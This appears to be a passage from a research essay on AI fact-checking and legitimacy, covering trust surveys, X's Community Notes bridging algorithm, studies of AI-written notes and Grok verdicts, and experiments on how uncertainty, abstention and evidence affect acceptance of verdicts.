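The possibility of an appeal cut the gap between good and bad outcomes by about half. The two columns come from separate surveys, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single survey. The vignettes also didn't specify whether anyone had appealed or what the result was. If a checker's verdicts are correct, most appeals should fail, and losing a second time may make an author angrier.

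Good procedure did not make up for deciding on improper grounds. When people read that a program had partly relied on race, they rated even good outcomes −34 on average, and an appeal raised that only to −25. For a fact-checker, the closest equivalent might be letting a verdict depend on the party of the person who posted the claim. If a fact-checker were caught doing that, an appeals process would probably not repair the damage.

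In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied how Americans judged decisions about employment and unemployment. Participants were more likely to see identical decisions as unfair, error-prone and opaque when an algorithm had made them, but not consistently more likely to see them as biased. Facebook users in Pan and colleagues' survey similarly thought that algorithms were neutral but did not trust them to decide well.

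### Do these surveys only measure agreement?

If people call a process legitimate whenever it gives the answer they wanted, legitimacy can't help with contested verdicts, because the people who most need convincing won't consider the process legitimate. Pan and colleagues' results support this objection, as do the survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

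Part of the connection between agreement and perceived legitimacy comes from how researchers measure legitimacy. One of Pan and colleagues' five statements was about satisfaction with how the decision was handled, and people are rarely satisfied with a decision they oppose. But agreement had similar effects when the researchers analysed each statement separately, so that statement can't explain the whole connection.

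People can also reasonably let their view of a checker's legitimacy depend partly on whether they agree with its verdicts. In the Bayesian model of trust, a verdict that seems wrong is evidence that the checker is unreliable, and people have good reason to deny authority to an unreliable checker.

The best reply to the objection is that process still matters when the outcome stays the same. Participants in Martel and colleagues' survey all imagined disagreeing with the decision, yet rated subject experts 1.2 points above an algorithm on a seven-point scale. In Pan and colleagues' survey, experts' advantage over algorithms did not detectably depend on whether people agreed with the decision, although a sample of 93 could easily be too small to detect such a pattern. The right to appeal mattered most to people judging a bad outcome.

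One weakness of this reply is that someone can calmly imagine experts ruling against them on an unnamed post, yet be furious when experts reject a claim they care about. Statements about who "should be the authority" also cover future decisions, so people may favour experts despite one disagreement because they expect experts to agree with them most of the time. Republicans' lower ratings of experts could reflect a lower expectation of agreement or a belief that experts are biased, and the survey can't separate the two.

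Even the most popular bodies scored only just above the midpoint when people imagined disagreeing with them. A good process may help more people tolerate a disputed verdict, but these surveys give little reason to think they would welcome it.

### Trust in news, fact-checkers and chatbots

Opinion polls usually ask only how much people trust an institution in general. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The figure was 51% among Democrats, 27% among independents and 8% among Republicans (Semafor, *Americans’ trust in media hits new low, poll finds*, 2025). The overall figure was 68% in 1972 (Axios, *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum*, 2025).

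The decline extends beyond the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, trust in news had fallen in 29 of them and stood at 37% overall, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell most in the Philippines, by ten points. Chua (2026), in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, links this drop to political division, attacks on the media and a shift to social media and AI tools.

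Even fewer people trust chatbots. Press Gazette reports that about a fifth of people in the same survey said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, and only 6% did in Britain. Trust was higher in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and India. A checker that most people in one country regard as a reasonable authority might therefore have very little standing in another.

The best-known American figure on fact-checkers is from 2019, when 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. It predates chatbots, the disputes over COVID-19, and the end of Meta's partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States. It also measures suspected bias, and people who suspect fact-checkers of bias may still think the alternatives are worse. In Martel and colleagues' survey four years later, Republicans rated fact-checkers well above algorithms and company bosses.

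### Which way chatbots seem to lean

People may think algorithms in general are impartial and still find particular chatbots biased. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers to political questions from 24 language models, without saying which model wrote each answer. Across 180,126 assessments on 30 topics, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, they thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports.

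Since the participants didn't know who had made each model, they must have been reacting to the answers themselves. The party split over Grok's fact-checks appeared when people knew the checks came from Grok, so both a chatbot's wording and its owner can probably arouse suspicion. The wording is easier to change than the owner. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw the answers as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

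These results provide little evidence about whether the chatbots' factual verdicts were biased. The topics mostly involved trade-offs between values, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). On factual questions, an accurate answer can look slanted because the evidence favours one party's position. The instruction to be neutral also made the models more ambivalent. Ambivalence may suit a question about the right level of taxation, but a checker that became ambivalent about whether a photograph was fake would gain a reputation for neutrality by giving worse answers. The study dates from May 2025, and the companies have released many newer models since.

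### Distrusting a checker and using it anyway

Low trust doesn't stop people from using chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the share of people who did so each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that only 44% of chatbot users said they trusted AI-generated news. The rest may find chatbots convenient, or check their answers elsewhere.

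Stated trust in AI-generated news is still related to chatbot use. Only 17% of people who didn't use chatbots trusted such news, and people used chatbots for news much more in countries where trust in it was higher. According to the report, this is because people use a chatbot deliberately, whereas they often come across news on social media by accident.

The same distinction could explain why fact-checkers' labels influence even people who distrust fact-checkers. Readers don't choose to see a label, so their distrust can weaken its effect but can't keep them from seeing it. People who distrust a chatbot, by contrast, may never ask it anything. But for the post's author, who doesn't choose to see the label either, it is a ruling, so labels need distrustful people's consent more than chatbots do, even though they reach those people more easily.

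Experience could change these attitudes in either direction. Martel and colleagues note that people's trust in AI rose considerably after GPT-4 talked with them about a conspiracy theory. But Treyger and colleagues found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions were more sceptical about what algorithms could do. The difference may be that the chatbot gave people reasons and let them reply, whereas an algorithm that rejects a job application usually does neither. Neither study tested this explanation.

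## AI fact-checking in use on X

People on X see AI verdicts mainly in replies from Grok or Perplexity and in AI-written Community Notes. The chatbots post their verdicts first, and users may or may not accept them. Under the bridging rule in Community Notes, a note is published only after raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful.

### How bridging works

Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, whichever side had more volunteers would decide what appeared. X instead fits a formula to all the ratings at once:

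predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the overall mean. The second, i_u, is the rater's leniency, which *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes as a person's tendency to rate notes helpful. The third, i_n, is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's factor by the note's factor.

The factors are positions on a scale. The algorithm isn't told which party raters support, but infers the scale from their ratings by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. The scale closely matches political leaning, as Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The product accounts for partisan support, so i_n measures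 how helpful people find the note whatever their side. A note appears if its i_n is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), and counts as not helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of +1. Left-leaning raters give one note an average of 0.9, and right-leaning raters give it 0.1. The formula fits these ratings if the note has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a factor of −0.4, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. Both groups give a second note 0.8, so its helpfulness is 0.5 and its factor is zero. Only the second note appears, even if 90 of every 100 raters lean left and the first note has the higher simple average (0.82 against 0.80).

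X's live system pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. It also holds back notes whose factor is 0.5 or more from the middle, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*.

Since the score measures agreement, a true note can fail, and a false one could pass if both sides shared the mistake. The limited evidence on accuracy is encouraging. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, and another in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, but other researchers did both studies.

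### What the display rule leaves out

A single scale can represent only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings using two scales. The first again matched left and right. They interpret the second, largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. If two conservatives, one who trusts the health authorities and one who doesn't, both find a note about vaccines helpful, the note has bridged a real disagreement, but X's formula places both raters at the same point on its scale.

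Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of the least divisive on the second scale and 11.7% of the most divisive. The two-scale version also gave the divisive notes low helpfulness scores, so some of them may have been less helpful, and X may have been right not to display them. But X's version can't distinguish a note that splits people by their trust in institutions from one that has little appeal to anybody. Disputes over vaccines and election results often seem to depend on that kind of trust.

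The display rule also excludes every note that says a post is accurate. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on posts that people had asked Grok about. None could appear, although raters marked them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% against 50.0%). Purnell (2026) reports in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, that AI writers can't submit such notes. Readers who doubt a true post therefore can't learn from Community Notes that it is true, although in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment most of the benefit of human fact-checks came from this kind of confirmation. The exclusion may also reduce the programme's credibility, because a programme that only disputes posts can't ease readers' suspicion that it would dispute any post.

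### How AI notes fare with raters

Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that propose notes. Volunteers rate these notes in the usual way, on a form that identifies them as AI-generated.

Li and Bakker built an AI system that writes notes on X posts and ran it for three months from November 2025. It searched the web and X with a Grok model, then used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write one. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings. All three groups of raters rated the AI notes higher on average.

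| Raters | Average share rating AI notes helpful | Average share rating human notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

These averages count every note equally, however few ratings it received. Li and Bakker also fitted a statistical model to the individual ratings, allowing for differences between raters and between notes. If x is a rater's position on the political scale, the model puts the AI notes' advantage, on the rating scale from 0 to 1, at

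0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²

For a rater in the middle, the advantage of AI notes over human notes is 0.104. At x = −0.5, on the left, it is 0.104 + 0.044 − 0.048, or about 0.10. At x = +0.5, on the right, it is 0.104 − 0.044 − 0.048, or about 0.01. Beyond about +0.55, the model predicts that raters prefer human notes, though predictions far from the centre depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A simpler model with three groups instead of a curve gives similar estimates, about 0.10 for left-leaning and neutral raters and 0.01 for right-leaning ones.

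The AI writer gained much more approval from the left and centre without losing any, on average, from the right. This can help a note pass the bridging test, but it is weak evidence that AI can persuade people on the right who reject human corrections. It also fits poorly with Hegemann's finding that AI labels worked best on Republicans. The AI notes relied more on mainstream outlets than the human notes did (7.7% cited Reuters, compared with 1.6%), which may have put off some right-leaning raters.

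The advantage looks smaller when one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the two ratings were equal. When they differed, the rater preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to fault them as argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). Critical raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, so the AI notes seem to have won approval more for their sources and tone than for making fewer mistakes. Their main weakness was correcting things that didn't need it. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

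### Two studies that seem to disagree

Purnell examined a much larger set, the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 18.0% appeared under a post, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In Li and Bakker's data, AI notes had the lower raw rate, 13.1% compared with 18.0% for human notes.

Most of the conflict comes from which human notes each study counted. Purnell counted all 392,451 notes that people wrote on X in the period, on any post. AI writers can work only on posts that users have flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their AI had also covered, and those notes appeared twice as often as human notes in general. Purnell's total also includes notes that call a post accurate, which can't appear. Without them, the share of human notes that appeared rises from 8.9% to about 10.9%.

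Timing explains much of the rest. X made posts available to AI writers only after enough people had flagged them, whereas human volunteers could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes were written before the AI note. Later notes get less attention, and the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Miller and colleagues say that in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. About 30% of Li and Bakker's AI notes had fewer than that, compared with 14% of the human notes.

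| Notes compared | AI notes that appeared | Human notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell, all notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Li and Bakker, written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Li and Bakker's AI notes appeared about as often as human notes when compared on equal terms. They were less likely to end with the status "not helpful" (1.1% against 4.1% in the full data). Other AI writers may do better or worse, since performance varied widely among Purnell's 24 accounts.

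Purnell also reports that 88.8% of AI notes that reached a final status were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. This comparison leaves out notes that never reached a final status, including those that a filter held back because their support was too one-sided, so it is least informative about the notes on which people disagreed most. Purnell's figures for political notes are more relevant, although the same problem with the choice of posts applies. Only 15.8% of the AI political notes and 5.7% of the human ones appeared.

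### A vote count in Los Angeles

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case in which Community Notes did not deliver a well-documented correction. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating California's vote counts. The changing numbers became supposed evidence that officials were rigging the count against a candidate, Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, who owns X, and several right-wing influencers amplified the allegation. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published explanations. People and AI systems both submitted Community Notes, but none passed the rating process.

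DiResta has studied election rumours over several elections and has supported Community Notes since 2022, arguing that a correction from the crowd can seem legitimate to people who distrust official sources. She later built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms and found that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still not appear. Evidence was also hard to find, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and an official may explain an incident in a Facebook post that a person can read but the bot can't. The bot then has to wait for a journalist to report the same facts.

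DiResta blames the Los Angeles failure on the need for consensus. Notes can also fail because too few people rate them, but a note on a claim Musk was promoting probably had enough raters.

### What requiring agreement costs

The overall share of notes that fail is a poor measure of how many useful notes are lost. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis of 1.76 million notes in which more than 90% had never appeared, but many of those were presumably duplicates, bad notes or notes on posts that few people saw. Purnell's breakdown is more useful. Of 22,499 AI notes still waiting for a final status, 7,040 lacked ratings, which implies that the filter for one-sided support had stopped the other 15,459, or about half of all the AI notes. Miller and colleagues give more weight to the shortage of raters, reporting that 54% of undecided notes from all writers had fewer than ten ratings.

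When a proposed note is not displayed, readers may take its absence as a sign that the post is accurate. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without a warning seem more accurate. On X, a missing note is very weak evidence that a post is true. Among the posts people asked Grok about, 7.0% of those it judged false had a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are right, a reader who thinks a post is as likely to be false as true should lower the probability that it is false only to 48.6% on seeing no note, and raise it to about 81% on seeing one.

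A note can also lose raters' agreement after it appears. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) describes a note that appeared within about three hours, correcting a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note was gone. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers were responsible, but CJR found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other.

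In return, the rule prevents the larger side from putting its opinions under the other side's posts. It also gives sceptical readers a reason to believe a note, because people like them rated it helpful. If X had shown the Los Angeles notes with support from only one side, people who believed the rumour could reasonably have taken the notes for their opponents' view.

Some of those believers would probably have been persuaded anyway, since fact-checkers' labels have some effect even on people who distrust fact-checkers. X loses that benefit whenever it holds back a correct note. Holding back notes seems worthwhile when the evidence is weak and a one-sided majority could easily be wrong, but much less so when the evidence is strong and many people believe the claim anyway. Bridging can't distinguish these cases because its formula uses only ratings, not the evidence.

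The rule also affects which notes get written. X sets each AI writer's daily quota by its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. Miller and colleagues report that a hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and one of 20% allows 500. X's own AI writer predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, discards drafts that look unlikely to succeed, and deletes submitted notes that are doing badly. This saves volunteers a lot of effort, but it also rewards AI writers for avoiding contested subjects. Purnell found that 22.2% of AI notes about celebrities and entertainment appeared, compared with 15.8% of political ones, so a bot that specialises in election rumours will tend to get a smaller quota than one that corrects celebrity gossip.

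X has also trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgment and presentation. Raters' approval is a good training target as long as they approve of notes for being correct. If they also reward a reassuring tone or a familiar source, training will make these more common in Grok's notes, whether or not the notes become more accurate.

### Asking a chatbot instead

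Unlike a Community Note, a chatbot's answer doesn't need anyone's approval before it appears. Wack and Warren compared the two on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about in early 2026. Grok had answered 30,390 requests about these posts, but only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note. Those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

Notes have two advantages over Grok's answers. A displayed note is visible to everyone who sees the post, while Wack and Warren report that *Asking Grok* found Grok's replies often reach only small audiences. Notes are also easier to check. All the AI notes in Purnell's study included at least one link, but only 30.4% of Grok's answers gave a link or named a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which a reader who distrusts Grok can't easily check.

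An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* found that both Grok and Perplexity agreed with professional fact-checkers less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other, with Perplexity at 57.7%. A revision from September 2026, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts instead of 100 and found that Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often (57.9%) as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). (It also reduced the count of requests from 1.67 million to 1.56 million.) Such low agreement among professionals suggests that many of the posts people ask about don't have a clear-cut verdict.

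People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, while on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. If Republicans keep to Grok and Democrats keep to Perplexity, they will sometimes get opposite verdicts on the same post from chatbots they chose themselves.

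The chatbots' verdicts don't always suit their users, though. Members of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Grok's Republican users must therefore see many posts from their own side rated inaccurate.

### What the records of use can't show

People may tag Grok because it is X's own chatbot, because others in the thread have done so, or because they want to ridicule the person who posted, so the choice of chatbot is not a reliable measure of trust. Wack and Warren classified 24.4% of requests to Grok as rhetorical or as containing no question, while Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows that the meaning of a request is hard to determine.

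Ratings of Community Notes have a similar limitation. Volunteers can rate a note helpful without having changed their minds, and they may differ from the people who believed the post. Andreou and Sirivianos also found that a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings. Reposts fall after a note appears, but the fall doesn't show whether people believed the note, since some may only have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of sharing a post with a correction underneath.

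Records of use can't easily establish causes either. Indicator, a news site, reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used Community Notes activity in the three months before Grok launched on X to project activity for the next three. There were fewer contributors, requests, notes and ratings than projected. Renault and colleagues also saw a fall in proposed notes and suspected that people were using chatbots instead, but said that their evidence didn't establish this. Anything else that changed on X at the same time could have contributed. If Grok is the cause, its quick answers are drawing away the volunteers Community Notes needs to work.

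### When the owner is also the checker

In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment, responses to Grok's fact-checks split by party when people knew the source. This doesn't show that Musk's ownership caused the split, because the experiment didn't separate it from the other things the name Grok brings to mind, including the chatbot's past behaviour, its users and what people have read about it.

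Other experiments suggest that ownership has some effect, but they don't settle how large it is. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, facts about Sam Altman's political donations made ChatGPT less persuasive, so information about the person in charge can matter even when the chatbot's arguments stay the same. However, He and colleagues found that openly slanted chatbots persuaded people on the opposing side nearly as well as people on their own side.

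A chatbot's ownership mainly affects the credibility of its replies. A reader who thinks Musk influences Grok's answers has a reason to discount those that suit him, though a good enough public record of Grok's accuracy could change that.

To a post's author, a Community Note is a ruling, so the ownership of AI note writers also raises the question of who is entitled to rule. In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the notes that appeared in the first three weeks of that month, and described them as anonymous bots run by a few hobbyists and researchers. The most active turned out to belong to X. DiResta counts six dominant AI writers run by the company, and Miller and colleagues confirm that X's writer operates through several accounts, uses Grok models and produced 52% of the notes that appeared in June.

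X hosts the posts, sets the rules for displaying notes, decides how many notes each AI writer may submit, and writes most of the notes that appear. Its competitors also depend on it, because most of the leading bots use Grok, which can read the full thread under a post in a way no other model can, according to Mahadevan in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*.

X argues that volunteers still decide which notes appear. Its own note writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as everyone else's, and neither the company nor Musk has a special vote. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows how much people value them. Leaving the decision to volunteers is a serious answer to the worry that X might force a slanted note on its users, because a note that pleased only Musk's supporters would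 fail the bridging test.

Volunteer approval does less to address worries about notes that never appear. Volunteers can approve only what someone has written, and 42% of the posts with a helpful note had notes from AI systems alone. A company could protect a claim without publishing anything false. Its AI writer could skip the claim, or the company could rely on a rule that lets a determined minority block a correction. Nothing in DiResta's account suggests that X interfered in Los Angeles, and that rule is enough to explain the missing notes. But Musk gained from their absence and owned the company that set the rule, so people who already distrusted him had no reason to be reassured.

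The best reassurance X offers is that outsiders can check how it scores notes, because it publishes the notes, their ratings and the scoring code. Wack and Warren found the lines of code that exclude notes confirming a post, and Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated the helpfulness scores closely enough to separate displayed notes from rejected ones almost perfectly. Someone who objects to a note on their post can find out how the ratings led to it, but if Grok calls them a liar, they can ask for its reasons without being able to tell whether those reasons produced the verdict.

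## How to word a contested verdict

People who can't see how a chatbot reached a verdict have to judge the verdict largely by its wording. Developers can influence how a chatbot expresses uncertainty, when it declines to answer, what evidence it shows and whose reporting it cites. Researchers have tested each of these choices, though mostly one at a time and seldom on claims that people feel strongly about. How much any of these choices can help depends on what people disagree about.

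### Facts, expert disagreement and values

People who argue about immigration may disagree about a fact, about something experts haven't settled, or about what kind of country they want. Often they disagree about all three at once.

"Immigrants commit more crime than citizens" is a factual claim, and records can largely settle it for a particular place and period. *Comparing Crime Rates Between Undocumented Immigrants, Legal Immigrants, and Native-Born US Citizens in Texas* (Light, He and Robey, 2020) found that US-born citizens were more than twice as likely as undocumented immigrants to be arrested for violent crimes. Many people would dispute that finding, but their number doesn't weaken the evidence.

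"Immigration lowers the wages of low-paid workers" is also a factual claim, but experts disagree about it. In the 1980 Mariel boatlift, about 125,000 Cubans arrived in Florida, and many settled in Miami. David Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990) found almost no effect on the wages of less skilled workers. George Borjas's *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017) looked at a narrower group, men who hadn't finished high school, and found a steep fall in their wages. Labeling the claim simply true or false would overstate what economists know.

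"There is too much immigration" expresses a value. Facts bear on it, but no set of facts makes it true or false.

| Claim | Who or what is in dispute | What a checker can fairly give |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants commit more crime than citizens | The public disputes fairly clear evidence | A verdict for a stated place and measure |
| Immigration lowers the wages of low-paid workers | Experts disagree | What each side found and why the findings differ |
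| There is too much immigration | People have different values | Relevant facts and no verdict |

People often confuse the crime claim with the value claim. A reader who wants less immigration may hear "immigrants don't commit more crime" as an attack on that preference, and a checker makes this reaction more likely by adding that immigrants enrich the country. The crime figures are irrelevant if the reader cares mainly about housing. They do matter to a reader whose reason was crime, but that reader can accept them and still want less immigration for another reason.

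The verdict on a factual claim can also depend on an unstated choice about what to measure. Suppose that young men commit 50 crimes a year per 1,000 people and everyone else commits 5, whether they are immigrants or citizens. If young men make up 30% of immigrants and 15% of citizens, immigrants commit 18.5 crimes per 1,000 people and citizens 11.75. Immigrants then commit over 50% more crime per head, although an immigrant is no more likely to offend than a citizen of the same age and sex. A police force planning its budget needs the overall rates, while someone wondering whether to fear a new neighbour needs the comparison by age and sex. Answering only "true" or "false" to the claim that immigrants commit more crime would therefore mislead one of them.

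Sorting disputes in this way takes judgment. A checker can wrongly call a matter a question of values to avoid an unwelcome finding, or present its own values as a finding. Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies most strongly to the second mistake, because knowing crime statistics doesn't entitle anyone to decide how many immigrants a country should admit.

### Stating uncertainty

Checkers may fear that admitting doubt will reduce trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this on 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone or with a statement of its uncertainty. The uncertainty was given either as a numerical range or only in words. People noticed it, but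 their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words.

A range such as "between 3.9% and 4.3%" may do better because it shows readers how far off the figure could be, which they would have to guess from "somewhat higher or lower". A checker can often give a range, for example by reporting both the police's and the organisers' estimates of a crowd instead of writing only that estimates vary. But these experiments were mostly about the size of a number, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a checker expresses doubt about whether a rumour is true.

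Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to that in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because fewer of them followed its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

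The two phrases also differ in meaning, since "I'm not sure" describes the system's own uncertainty and "it's not clear" describes uncertainty in the subject itself. If a chatbot has found only one report of an event, it should admit that its search found too little. If economists disagree about wages, "I'm not sure" hides the more useful information that experts haven't settled the question.

People rely more on verdicts stated with confidence, even when the confidence is unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, each verdict with a certainty score. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. They used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. But the researchers had picked the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty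 ones, so the extra reliance did not help participants.

A certainty score is therefore useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts with a score of 80% turn out to be right. Readers also have to know what the number means. One verdict in the experiment was "False", with 31% certainty. That score was based on how evenly the model had divided its probability between "true" and "false", and wasn't the probability that the verdict was right. But a reader could easily conclude from it that the claim was 69% likely to be true.

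### Declining to answer

A checker with serious doubts can decline to give a verdict. Before Britain's 2024 general election, Google's Gemini frequently refused to answer election questions that ChatGPT-4o generally answered, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Such refusals seem to have become rarer. Popular Information cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showing that the share of prompts chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later.

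*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's abstaining on some decisions affects whether people accept the advice it does give. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group had an AI that advised every time. The other group read that their AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help, and on two of the middle decisions it displayed "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules.

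| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% accepted the later advice | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstaining differed reliably between self-rated experts and people less confident in their own expertise, although the fall in the second group could have been due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to being spared the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own opinion. Self-rated experts made up only a quarter of the sample, so the two changes almost cancel out on average.

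People who dispute a fact-check often think they know the subject well, so they may resemble the self-rated experts more than the other participants. But fact-checkers can take only limited encouragement from the experiment. The AI abstained at random and never gave bad advice, so following its advice could do no harm, though it sometimes meant swapping one good option for another. In cases where that AI would have abstained, the version that always advised recommended a second good option, sometimes to people who had already chosen well. Self-rated experts may have been reacting partly to those unhelpful suggestions. The experiment was also about credit cards, so participants' politics were not at stake.

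Abstaining also makes a checker look more accurate while making it less useful. Suppose a chatbot receives 700 simple claims, on which it is right 95% of the time, and 300 contested ones, on which it is right 65% of the time. If it answers everything, it is right 86% of the time. If it declines the contested claims, its accuracy rises to 95%, but 195 people who would have received a correct answer get none. Readers may also misinterpret an abstention, as they seem to have done with ChatGPT's "unsure" labels on false headlines. A chatbot that has found some evidence can avoid both problems by describing that evidence, saying which verdict it supports and explaining what is missing.

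### Showing evidence and reasons

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants could open two documents on which the AI had based each verdict. The documents appeared in the same window as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Three people never opened any. When asked what they based their decisions on, participants named the evidence 67.8% of the time, the AI's explanation 51.8% and its bare verdict 41.1%.

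People seldom look this hard at links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants clicked on an AI's sources in only 10–28% of cases. Outside the laboratory, one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). So if readers need to see a decisive sentence, the checker should quote it in the answer and add the link for context. The participants were also doing a paid task with up to five minutes for each claim, which is longer than most people will spend on a reply on X.

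The experiment also compared explanations. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the score. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts.

| | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
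| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences are small and could be due to chance, but they go in the same direction in both columns. If they are real, explaining a verdict makes people slightly more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong, and doesn't help them tell which it is. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. For the 31% verdict, the system listed one sentence that made it more certain and two passages that made it less certain, one of which was part of that same sentence.

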